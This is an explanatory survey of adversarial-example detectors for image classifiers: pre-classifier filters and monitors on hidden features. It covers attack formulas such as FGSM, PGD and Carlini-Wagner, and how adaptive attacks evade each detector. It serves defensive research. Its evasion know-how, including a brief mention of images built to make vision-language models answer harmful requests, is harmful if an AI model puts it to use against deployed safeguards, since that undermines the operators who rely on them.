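# Detector networks for adversarial examples: input filters and monitors on hidden features

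## Adversarial examples and what a detector adds to a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the familiar cases, the input is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier gives it a different label, often with high confidence. A detector network is a second model, trained to label each input as benign or adversarial so that the system using the classifier can set the adversarial ones aside.

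### The classifier, its logits and its loss

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class probabilities. CIFAR-10, a standard test set for this research, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (trucks, airplanes and so on). Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. They pass through a chain of layers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, layer $i$ computes

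$$F^i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^i \cdot F^{i-1}(x) + b^i),$$

where the matrix $A^i$ and the vector $b^i$ hold the weights that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of the intermediate layers are the network's hidden features. The last layer yields one raw score per class, the logits $Z(x)$, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

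The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is on an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

An attacker can use the same computation to take the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights. For each of the 3,072 colour values, this gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing it raises the loss. The attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the colour values accordingly.

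### What counts as a small change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a network label $x + r$ as a class the attacker chose, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered image in a random sample as an ostrich.

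Which change is "shortest" depends on how distance is measured. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, its L2 distance is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and its L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. A perturbation budget, ε, caps one of these distances. The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image, each by at most eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

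The two distances allow different changes. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 covers an L2 distance of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, about 1.74. The usual L2 limit of 0.5 forbids that change but lets the attacker move a single value by half its range. Both limits are standard settings on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, 4/255 is also a standard setting there. Neither distance matches human perception very well, and researchers use them mostly because they are easy to compute and other researchers use them.

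### Three attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves up or down by exactly ε, the most the L-infinity budget allows. If the loss were linear in the image, no attack within that budget could do better.

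Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small step can do harm using a single unit that multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and adds up the results. Shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With a budget of 8/255 and 3,072 inputs, the increase is about $96m$, although each input moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically shifting the sum by about $1.7m$ if the weights are all of similar size.

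The measurements of Szegedy and colleagues fit this account. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the images, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. With adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large, it got none right. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) relays an objection to the linear account from Tanay and Griffin, that the unit's normal output also grows with $n$, so the disturbance need not get larger relative to that output. Tanay and Griffin instead blame class boundaries that lie close to the data at a slight tilt, which would also allow the attack to work.

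One step is crude, because the loss of a deep network curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on this attack, whose step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

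Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack starts at a random point within the budget. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of two levels each with a budget of eight, which is enough to reach the edge and then keep moving along it.

PGD's extra steps make it much stronger than the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 95.2% accuracy on clean images, 32.7% under the one-step attack and 3.5% under PGD, with a budget of eight levels for both attacks. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no other attack relying only on gradients will do much better.

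That conjecture does not cover attacks that don't use gradients. On one of their own MNIST networks, PGD found no adversarial examples even at an L2 distance of 4.5, but an attack that uses no gradients showed that the network was considerably more fragile than this result suggested. The network had learned to threshold its input pixels, which probably hid the useful gradient. A failed PGD attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

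PGD takes the budget as given and pushes the loss as high as it can. The attack in Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, starts from the opposite end and looks for the smallest change that works. For a target class $t$, its L2 version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second compares the target's logit with the highest other logit, and it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ the image only just crosses into the target class, while a larger $\kappa$ makes the classifier misclassify it with more confidence. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ at which the attack still succeeds, using twenty rounds of binary search with 10,000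 gradient steps in each.

Using logits instead of probabilities matters a good deal here because the softmax output is almost flat around a clean image. For one objective built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole path between them.

Using logits and randomly drawn target classes, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image at an average L2 distance of 0.33. Spread evenly over the image, this distance is a change of about 1.5 levels out of 255 per colour value. On ImageNet, the L-infinity version of the attack could produce any chosen label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel.

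### Examples that transfer

All three attacks need the network's gradients. An attacker without them can often use another model's gradients instead, because an adversarial example made for one model frequently fools another. Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect, called transfer, in the paper that named adversarial examples, and found it even between networks that shared no training images. Among six small MNIST models, examples made for one fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time. Examples made for a network with 200 units per hidden layer fooled a network with 100 units on 20.3% of images, while examples made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network on 6.6%.

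Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. In one of their tests, when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Adversarial examples transferred from another network are still weaker than those made using the target's own gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% when the attack used its own gradients, but only to 86.0% when the examples came from an ordinarily trained copy. Anyone who tests a defence only on transferred examples may therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

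### From correct labels to rejection

Researchers first responded to these attacks by trying to make the classifier label altered images correctly. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet managed this, and that researchers had turned to detection because of the difficulty. They counted ten detection schemes in seven papers from a single year.

Mądry's 45.8%, also from 2017, was real progress. It came from adversarial training, which means training on PGD examples with their correct labels. But it left more than half of the images open to attack and lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Results have since improved, but both problems remain. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

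Detection seemed to avoid this tradeoff. A detector only has to decide whether an input is adversarial, without recovering the original label. The classifier can stay unchanged, so the drawback in ordinary use is an occasional false alarm. In 2017, researchers hoped that detection would also be easier than correct classification, but they had little evidence for it.

An alarm is useful only if the system can act on it. The simplest response is to refuse the input; a face-recognition lock, for example, can stay shut. A system can also fall back on something slower or more cautious, such as a second sensor or a hardened classifier that is less accurate on clean inputs, or it can ask a person. Metzen and colleagues at Bosch had this last option in mind for partly autonomous machines, which would switch off autonomous operation, request human intervention and warn the operator that someone may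 be manipulating the system. These responses don't help much where stopping is dangerous, or where the attacker would be satisfied with a shutdown and can set off the alarm deliberately.

### Attackers and error rates

How good a detector appears depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A static attack targets only the classifier. An adaptive attack tries to fool both the classifier and the detector, usually by adding the detector's output to the objective that the attacker optimises. Either kind of attack can be white-box, where the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, or black-box, where the attacker has neither and must query the system from outside or rely on transfer from another model.

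Carlini and Wagner test each detector against three opponents. The first is static. The second is adaptive and has full white-box access. The third knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its weights. This opponent trains a substitute on similar data, attacks that, and hopes the examples transfer to the original. Carlini and Wagner treat the static test as a minimum that any detector should pass easily.

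Metzen and colleagues note that white-box access to the detector is a strong assumption, since a system usually does not reveal the detector's output. This is a fair point, but secrecy protects less than it seems to, because adversarial examples can transfer between models.

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag an input when the score exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. A true-positive rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate, and how many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare attacks are.

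In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked their own CIFAR-10 detector with an adaptive, white-box form of PGD at 8/255. The detector caught 21.5% of the adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 38.8% at 5%. They also report a bypass rate, the share of inputs that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. Among attacks that had already fooled the classifier, it was about 57%.

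### Two places to attach a detector

A detector can run before the classifier or alongside it. A detector that runs first acts as a filter, taking the image as input and possibly rejecting it before the classifier runs. Gong and colleagues designed one such detector, which Carlini and Wagner examined. It is a separate network that learns from clean images and altered copies of them, and after training it needs no access to the classifier's internals.

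A monitor is a detector that runs alongside the classifier and takes as input the hidden features the classifier computes on the way to its answer. Metzen and colleagues built one as a small subnetwork that branches off the main network at a chosen layer. They trained the classifier first, froze its weights, and then trained only the branch, which estimates the probability that the input is adversarial.

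## A filter that inspects the input before the classifier

The simplest filter is an ordinary image classifier with only two classes, benign and adversarial. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) built one in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. They first trained a classifier, $f_1$, on clean images. They then made an adversarial copy of every training image by running the fast gradient sign method, or a version of it aimed at a chosen class, against $f_1$. They labelled the clean images 0 and the copies 1, and trained a separate network, $f_2$, to tell them apart from the pixels alone. In use, $f_2$ checks each image first and passes only those it labels 0 to $f_1$.

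For Gong and colleagues, the filter's main advantage is that an operator can add it to an existing system without modifying anything.

### What Gong's results cover

Gong and colleagues tested the filter on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the filter's accuracy on four kinds of test image. The last two columns come from what they call a second-round attack, in which they ran the gradient attack against the filter itself.

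| Test set | Clean | Altered to fool the classifier | Clean, then altered against the filter | Altered for the classifier, then against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| SVHN | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The results in the first two columns are close to perfect, but the filter was detecting the trace that the attack leaves in the pixels, whether or not the attack had worked. On SVHN, the classifier still labelled about a quarter of the altered images correctly, and the filter flagged those too. Gong and colleagues found that the filter's accuracy on a set of altered images was always near 100% or near 0%. The near-0% results appeared when the attack method or budget differed from those in training.

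The second-round attack was meant to test whether altered images could get past the filter and, if so, whether they would still fool the classifier. None got past the filter, so the table in the paper gives no figure for the classifier. The attack used only the filter's gradient, and it belonged to the same family of attacks that the filter was trained on. A gradient-sign step changes every pixel by a fixed amount, which is probably the pattern that the filter detects, so each attempt to hide the first alteration may have added more evidence of tampering. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the filter with an adaptive attack.

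The third results column is odder, because nearly all the clean images that the attack had pushed across the filter's boundary set off the alarm. This is a problem if the attacker wants false alarms, but Gong and colleagues don't regard it as one, since their aim is to block adversarial images.

The training attack was also easy to spot. In a separate CIFAR-10 run with a budget of 0.03, about the usual 8/255, the filter was right on 99.96% of clean images and 99.97% of altered ones. Changing every colour value by 0.03 gives an L2 distance of about 1.66, roughly ten times the average of 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed against the undefended CIFAR-10 network in their study of detectors. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the filter and trained it on examples from their attack, it still detected 98% of new ones on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it caught 70% of them but also flagged 40%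 of clean images. They remark that the filter's designers never claimed it would work on CIFAR-10, which seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 row in Gong's results.

### An extra class in place of a second network

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, arrived at a similar design by starting from a statistical test. The test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares two samples by looking for the function whose average differs most between them. For most of the attacks and datasets they tried, a batch of 50 adversarial inputs was enough for the test to show that the batch did not come from the training distribution. However, the test can't be used to identify which inputs in a mixed batch are adversarial, and it doesn't work on a single image. Its success also depended on the attack. Carlini and Wagner found that it failed to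 detect their own attack on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images.

Grosse and colleagues added an extra class to the classifier so that it could flag individual adversarial inputs. For MNIST's ten digits, this meant an eleventh output. They trained an ordinary classifier, made adversarial copies of its training images, and then trained a new classifier on both, with every copy labeled as the extra class. Adversarial images made up one-third of each training batch. Detection adds almost no computation to inference because there is no separate filter to run. However, the operator has to replace the classifier, and on MNIST its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The new classifier assigned about 0.5% of clean images to the extra class.

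The network can now flag an altered image, give it its original label, or misclassify it. Grosse and colleagues report that the network flagged 99.93% of MNIST images altered by the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3, and misclassified 0.06%. They also tested the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few well-chosen pixels. The network flagged 83.76% of these images and misclassified 16.22%.

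Grosse and colleagues made these examples against the new network, including its extra class, so the test was harder than a purely static one. But the fast gradient sign method only pushes an image away from its correct class, so it can push the image into the extra class, where it counts as detected. For JSMA, they always targeted an ordinary digit, which may be part of the reason JSMA did better.

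The extra class gave little protection on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by binary features. The error rate under the fast gradient sign method stayed at about 92%. JSMA also still succeeded, though it had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues correctly describe this as a 150% increase, but it starts from a very low base. The extra class is no more robust to an adaptive attack than Gong's filter.

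### Principal components and the borders of MNIST

Both of these designs use a network to find the difference between clean and altered pixels. The alternative is to choose a property of the image, measure it, and set a threshold. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) does this with principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in which a set of images varies, from most to least. For a collection of photographs, the top components describe broad patterns of light and colour, while the bottom ones describe fine combinations of pixels that hardly vary from one natural image to the next.

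If $C = U\Sigma U^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the training images, with the component directions in $U$ and their variances in $\Sigma$, the detector computes

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2} U^\top x$$

for a centred image $x$. This step, called whitening, expresses the image in terms of the components and divides each coefficient by its usual spread. A small disturbance along a bottom component therefore becomes large, because the usual spread there is tiny. The detector takes the variance of the last coefficients, from the 2,500th onward for CIFAR-10 and from the 700th of 784 for MNIST, and a high variance marks the image as adversarial.

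Hendrycks and Gimpel report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that their detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 100% against the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Against an iterative attack with smaller steps, it reached 100% on MNIST and just over 92% on the other two.

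They also tried to evade it themselves by adding a penalty that kept the variance within one standard deviation of the clean average. With this penalty, the search found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. But every MNIST image altered by the fast gradient sign method had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average, which should have raised suspicion about this seemingly strong evidence.

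Carlini and Wagner traced the cause to how MNIST was constructed. Its digits are centered, so the border pixels are zero in nearly every image. The bottom components consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. Whitening divides by the square root of such tiny variances, so even a faint grey dot at the border produces an enormous coefficient. Typical attacks change border pixels along with all the others, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black.

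CIFAR-10 has no such margin, so border pixels can't explain the 92.8% that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured there. Carlini and Wagner saw no detectable difference on CIFAR-10 between clean images and the examples from their attack. The results more likely disagree because Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the nearest adversarial example and disturbs the image less. An attacker who knows about the detector can also avoid changing the bottom components. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that later attacks might bypass each of their detectors completely, but hoped that using several together would force the changes to become more conspicuous.

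### Fifty-one statistics

A recent filter combines many such measurements. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, reduce each image to 51 numbers:

- Nine describe its frequency spectrum, such as the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands.
- Thirty-nine describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Most of these form a histogram of the directions in which it changes.
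- Two measure the density of edges and the strength of texture.
- One is an MMD score for how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

A small classifier then makes the decision. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many shallow decision trees. These classifiers have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, compared with about a million for a typical deep detector, and the operator can see which measurements influenced a decision. The frequency measurements mattered most in XGBoost.

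Yang and colleagues used 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 normal images for each attack. When training and test images came from the same attack, XGBoost's accuracy was 99.75% for the fast gradient sign method, 99.85% for PGD and 99.70% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. It was 99.50% on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images. When the test attack differed from the training attack, accuracy across the three classifiers ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. The paper describes DAmageNet as reserved for testing but also gives results for classifiers trained on it, so its role in the set-up is unclear.

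The result for Carlini and Wagner's attack is far better than the one they got from a pixel network on CIFAR-10. The measurements may really be that much better, but the attack's settings also affect how much it changes an image, and accuracy depends on the size of the change. Yang and colleagues tested the filter on images built to make vision-language models answer harmful requests. It was right 98.20% of the time when the change to the image had no limit, but 86.82% of the time at a budget of 16/255, which is still four times the standard ImageNet budget.

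Yang and colleagues also argue theoretically that clean and adversarial images are separable. They show that if the 51 measurements of an image, $\phi(x)$, differ enough from $\phi(x')$, some linear classifier puts $x$ and $x'$ on opposite sides. Their boundary cuts the line from $\phi(x)$ to $\phi(x')$ at the midpoint, which works for any two distinct points. But a detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and this construction gives a new one for every pair. The argument also assumes that the attack changes the measurements, but an attacker could try to change the label without changing them. The paper reports no adaptive attack, so its accuracies are for attackers who are unaware of the filter.

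### A filter for particle collisions

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) extends the same method from images to particle physics, where nobody expects a malicious attacker. Physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and use them on real ones, and they worry that the simulation may be wrong in ways their checks don't catch. Those checks mostly compare simulated and real data on the distribution of each measured quantity and the correlations between pairs.

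The CONSERVAttack method searches for changes that would pass these checks. It uses the sign of the classifier's gradient to propose several new values for each quantity in a collision, then picks the one that least disturbs the distributions and correlations over the whole dataset. On a task that separates Higgs boson signals from background using 30 quantities per collision, the attack changed the classifier's answer for 89% of collisions on average.

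Bechtle and colleagues built the filter by training a second network to separate clean collisions from altered ones. They label adversarial inputs 0 and clean ones 1, the reverse of Gong's convention, which matters when comparing thresholds or code. They repeated the procedure ten times from different random starting weights and tested each filter on examples made in the other runs. This test assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and the data but not the weights. About 70% of the altered collisions fooled the undefended classifier. After the filter removed those it recognised, the figure was between 5% and 8%. Adversarial training reduced it only to between 15% and 20%.

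This is a good result, but against a fairly weak attack. Bechtle and colleagues started with white-box attacks and moved to this test partly because networks that resist white-box attacks are very hard to build. Their attack also doesn't account for the filter. The experiment does show that a learned filter can pick up more than simple statistics, since the attack kept those almost unchanged.

At inference, the filter adds one more pass through a network for every input. Here it has the same layers as the classifier, so each collision it lets through needs about twice the computation. The filter also rejects clean data. On a second task, which separates two kinds of particle jets, it accepted only around 80% of clean collisions at strict thresholds. The rate was nearly the same for real collisions recorded in 2012, none of which the filter had trained on. The filter rejected some clean collisions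 in two, three or four of the ten runs, more often than chance would explain. Retraining it would not reliably prevent these rejections, because something in the data itself resembles an attack.

Bechtle and colleagues use a two-dimensional toy problem to show how this can happen. The signal is a round cloud of points, and the background forms a ring around it. To fool the classifier, the attack has to move background points into the cloud, where a filter can't reject them without also rejecting many genuine signal points. The filter caught 56.8% of the altered points and wrongly rejected 21.2% of the clean ones. It did better on the real tasks, probably because their inputs have 30 or 87 quantities, which gives altered inputs more ways to differ from clean ones.

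### Rejecting an input or cleaning it

Gong and colleagues call their filter a "preprocessing step", a term that also covers a different kind of defence, which changes every input before it reaches the classifier to try to remove the adversarial part. Carlini and Wagner examined one such proposal, which blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block. On MNIST, the blur alone made 80% of their weaker adversarial examples harmless, but it gave no protection once they included it in the attack.

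A cleaner of this kind never refuses an input, so it raises no false alarms. But every image loses some detail, and the operator never learns of an attack. A filter leaves the images it accepts unchanged, and its alarms can alert the operator to attacks. An attacker often needs many attempts to find one that works. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) points out that an online service that detects the failed attempts can identify the client responsible and block it before one succeeds.

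Feature squeezing, introduced by Xu and colleagues, uses cleaning to detect adversarial images. It simplifies, or squeezes, the image and runs the classifier on both the original and the squeezed copy. The two answers should be much the same for an unaltered photograph, but they often disagree for an adversarial one because it depends on fine detail that squeezing tends to destroy.

They used two main kinds of squeezing. One reduces the number of levels that each colour value can take, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. The other smooths the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and this removes large changes to a few pixels. He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe how the detector combines them. It runs the classifier on the original image and on one copy of each kind, which gives three lists of class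 probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$, and computes

$$s(x) = \max_{i,j} \|p_i - p_j\|_1,$$

where the L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between two lists. The score runs from 0, when all three lists agree, to 2, when two of them put all their probability on different classes. The system rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

Xu and colleagues tested eleven static attacks and detected 98% of adversarial images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false-positive rates of around 5%. A follow-up paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Adaptive attackers defeat the method, as He and colleagues showed.

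Feature squeezing has no second network to train, so it needs no adversarial examples for training and avoids the dependence on a particular attack that limits Gong's filter. It isn't quite an input filter, because it can't reject an input until the classifier has run at least twice. It compares only the classifier's final outputs, not its hidden features.

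## A monitor that reads the classifier's hidden features

A monitor reads the classifier's hidden features, which feature squeezing does not use. An adversarial change that is nearly invisible in the pixels must grow as it passes through the layers, because by the last layer it is large enough to change the label. It may therefore be easier to detect in an intermediate layer than in the image.

### A branch on a frozen classifier

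Metzen and colleagues train their branch, with the classifier's weights frozen, on the same kind of data as Gong's filter: $N$ clean images with the label 0 and $N$ adversarial copies with the label 1. Each image runs through the classifier as far as the chosen layer. In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a stack of grids called feature maps, one for each filter that the layer applies. The branch, itself a small convolutional network, takes these maps as input and outputs $p_{adv}$, the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. Training adjusts the branch to reduce the cross-entropy

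$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\left(1-p_{adv}(x_i)\right)+\log p_{adv}(x_i^{adv})\right].$$

For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. It classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly. Metzen and colleagues trained it on 45,000 images and held out 5,000 to choose the best version, then used the same split for the branch.

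They tested the fast gradient sign method, ten-step versions of it in L-infinity and L2 forms, and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest estimated class boundary, and repeats until the classifier's label changes. The L-infinity limits for the gradient attacks ranged from one to four levels out of 255, well below the usual eight, so these changes were fainter than the ones used to train Gong's filter.

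The test set paired each clean image with its altered copy, so guessing would score 50%. The detector branch was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for those that cut it below 10%. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often but were easier to detect. Relative to how much each attack lowered the classifier's accuracy, DeepFool was the hardest to detect and the one-step attack was the easiest.

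These are good results for changes that nobody can see, but if the error rate is the same for clean and adversarial images, an accuracy of 80% means that the monitor flags one clean image in five. The attacks were also fairly weak. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the monitor and found that it caught 81% of the examples from their own static attack while flagging 28% of clean images.

A monitor trained on small changes also recognised larger ones from the same attack, but training on large changes did not generalise to small ones. Similarly, training on the ten-step attack generalised to the one-step attack, but not the other way round. It therefore seems better to train on the weakest changes that still fool the classifier, although these are also harder to learn to detect.

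### Where to attach the branch

Metzen and colleagues tried attaching the detector at several points along the residual network, setting each attack to the smallest budget that pushed the classifier below 30% accuracy. A middle position worked best for the one-step and ten-step attacks. They point out that the feature maps there still have the image's full resolution, but the features are already more abstract than raw pixels. Later layers shrink the maps, which probably blurs a fine pattern spread across the image.

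Unlike the other attacks, DeepFool was easiest for the branch to detect from the deepest position, which Metzen and colleagues used for their main DeepFool results. They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its disturbance is too faint to detect until it has passed through most of the network.

The best layer to monitor therefore depends on the attack, which the operator doesn't know in advance. It also depends on the classifier, so the middle position is a reasonable first guess but needs testing on each new network.

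### Ten classes of ImageNet

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so Metzen and colleagues repeated the static test on full-sized photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They used VGG16, a convolutional network without residual connections, and attached the branch after its fourth pooling layer. The branch had five convolutional layers with 196 filters each. They trained it for 500 passes over the data, compared with 20 for CIFAR-10.

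Detection accuracy was at least 85% in every setting except the ten-step L2 attack at its smallest budget, where the branch did no better than guessing. This failure came from training, since a branch trained on larger perturbations from the same attack detected the small ones with 78% accuracy.

Some results reversed between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, a branch trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks. On the ImageNet classes, a branch trained on the L-infinity form of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks, while one trained on the one-step attack scored only 61% on the L2 form of DeepFool. The test used only 500 clean photographs, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The best attack to train on seems to depend on the classifier and the data.

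### Why such small changes are detectable

Metzen and colleagues explain their results using Tanay and Griffin's account, in which class boundaries lie close to the data at a slight tilt. Natural images fill only a thin, curved region, often called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. An attack moves an image off this manifold towards a nearby class boundary. The branch only has to recognise movement in the few directions that lead to a boundary, which it can learn from the adversarial training images. Recognising every way of leaving the manifold would be too much for a small network.

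This works only if attacks change images in a regular way. Many different changes will fool the classifier on any given image, and if an attack produced one of them haphazardly, the branch would have no general pattern to learn. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found single patterns that fool a classifier when added to almost any image, which suggests some regularity, but they had also found many such patterns with little in common. Metzen and colleagues infer from their detection accuracies that the attacks they tested produce consistent changes.

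If they are right, the monitor detects patterns produced by particular attack algorithms, and a different algorithm could produce different patterns. This would explain why a monitor trained on one attack often fails to detect another. Metzen and colleagues suggest adding randomness to attacks to make them harder to detect. They also found that an attacker who follows the monitor's gradient can fool both the monitor and the classifier, and they developed a training method to counter this.

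### Activation codes and cascades

A monitor doesn't have to be a neural network. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, in *SafetyNet*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial images switch on unusual combinations of units in the classifier's late layers. They round each unit's output to one of two or four values, which turns the layer into a discrete code $c$. A support vector machine then compares the code with stored examples $c_i$ from training:

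$$f(c) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|c-c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b.$$

Here $y_i$ gives the class of a stored code, clean or adversarial, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$. Because each unit takes one of two values, the squared distance is the number of units on which two codes differ. When $\sigma$ is small, only stored codes very similar to the input's code affect the result. Lu and colleagues chose this design partly to deprive attackers of a useful gradient, since rounding has none and the exponential is almost flat away from the stored codes.

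They also suggest why the codes should differ. A network of ReLU units divides the space of images into a vast number of cells, and within each cell the same units are on. Most cells contain no training image, so nothing in training forces the outputs there to stay small. An attacker can look for a nearby cell with large, misleading outputs, but reaching it means crossing many cell borders, and at each one some unit switches on or off.

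On CIFAR-10, SafetyNet was about as accurate as Metzen's branch when the training and test attacks were the same, even though rounding discarded most of the detail in the features. When the attacks differed, SafetyNet did better. Lu and colleagues think the rounding removes subtle features that would only mislead the detector. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, DeepFool got past the detector more often, probably because it could change the label to a closely related class without causing strange activations. It was much weaker when it had to push the correct label out of the classifier's top five.

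The false-positive rate is easier to judge in their application, SceneProof, which checks whether a photograph and its depth map show the same real scene. One detector on a late layer of the classifier flagged 88.6% of altered fake pairs and 81.0% of altered real ones, but also 17.1% of unaltered fake pairs and 11.6% of unaltered real ones. Rejecting a fake pair does no harm here, but wrongly flagging one in nine unaltered real pairs is a lot. The detector also flagged 79.2% of pairs that had only been heavily JPEG-compressed. SceneProof counts those as fakes, but a general-purpose monitor that flagged them would reject many harmless images.

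In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li used features from many layers instead of one. Like Hendrycks and Gimpel, they started with principal components, but they computed them from the hidden features of a VGG network at its first fully connected layer. Adversarial images had ordinary values on the top components, but on the bottom ones some lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean. A classifier built on these bottom components separated adversarial images from normal ones with 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because the bottom components contribute almost nothing to the label, so an attacker who knew of the defence could easily bring them back to normal values.

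Li and Li turned instead to simpler statistics from the convolutional layers. Each filter produces a value at every position in the image, and they treat these values as a sample from a distribution. For each filter, they record the minimum, the maximum and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also record the average size of the normalised principal component coefficients. A linear support vector machine uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

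When the monitor read a single layer of AlexNet, its accuracy rose steadily with depth, from 57.5% to 79.0%. On VGG-16, accuracy peaked early at 84.1%, then fell to between 71% and 75% in the deeper layers tested. This is more evidence that the best depth varies between networks.

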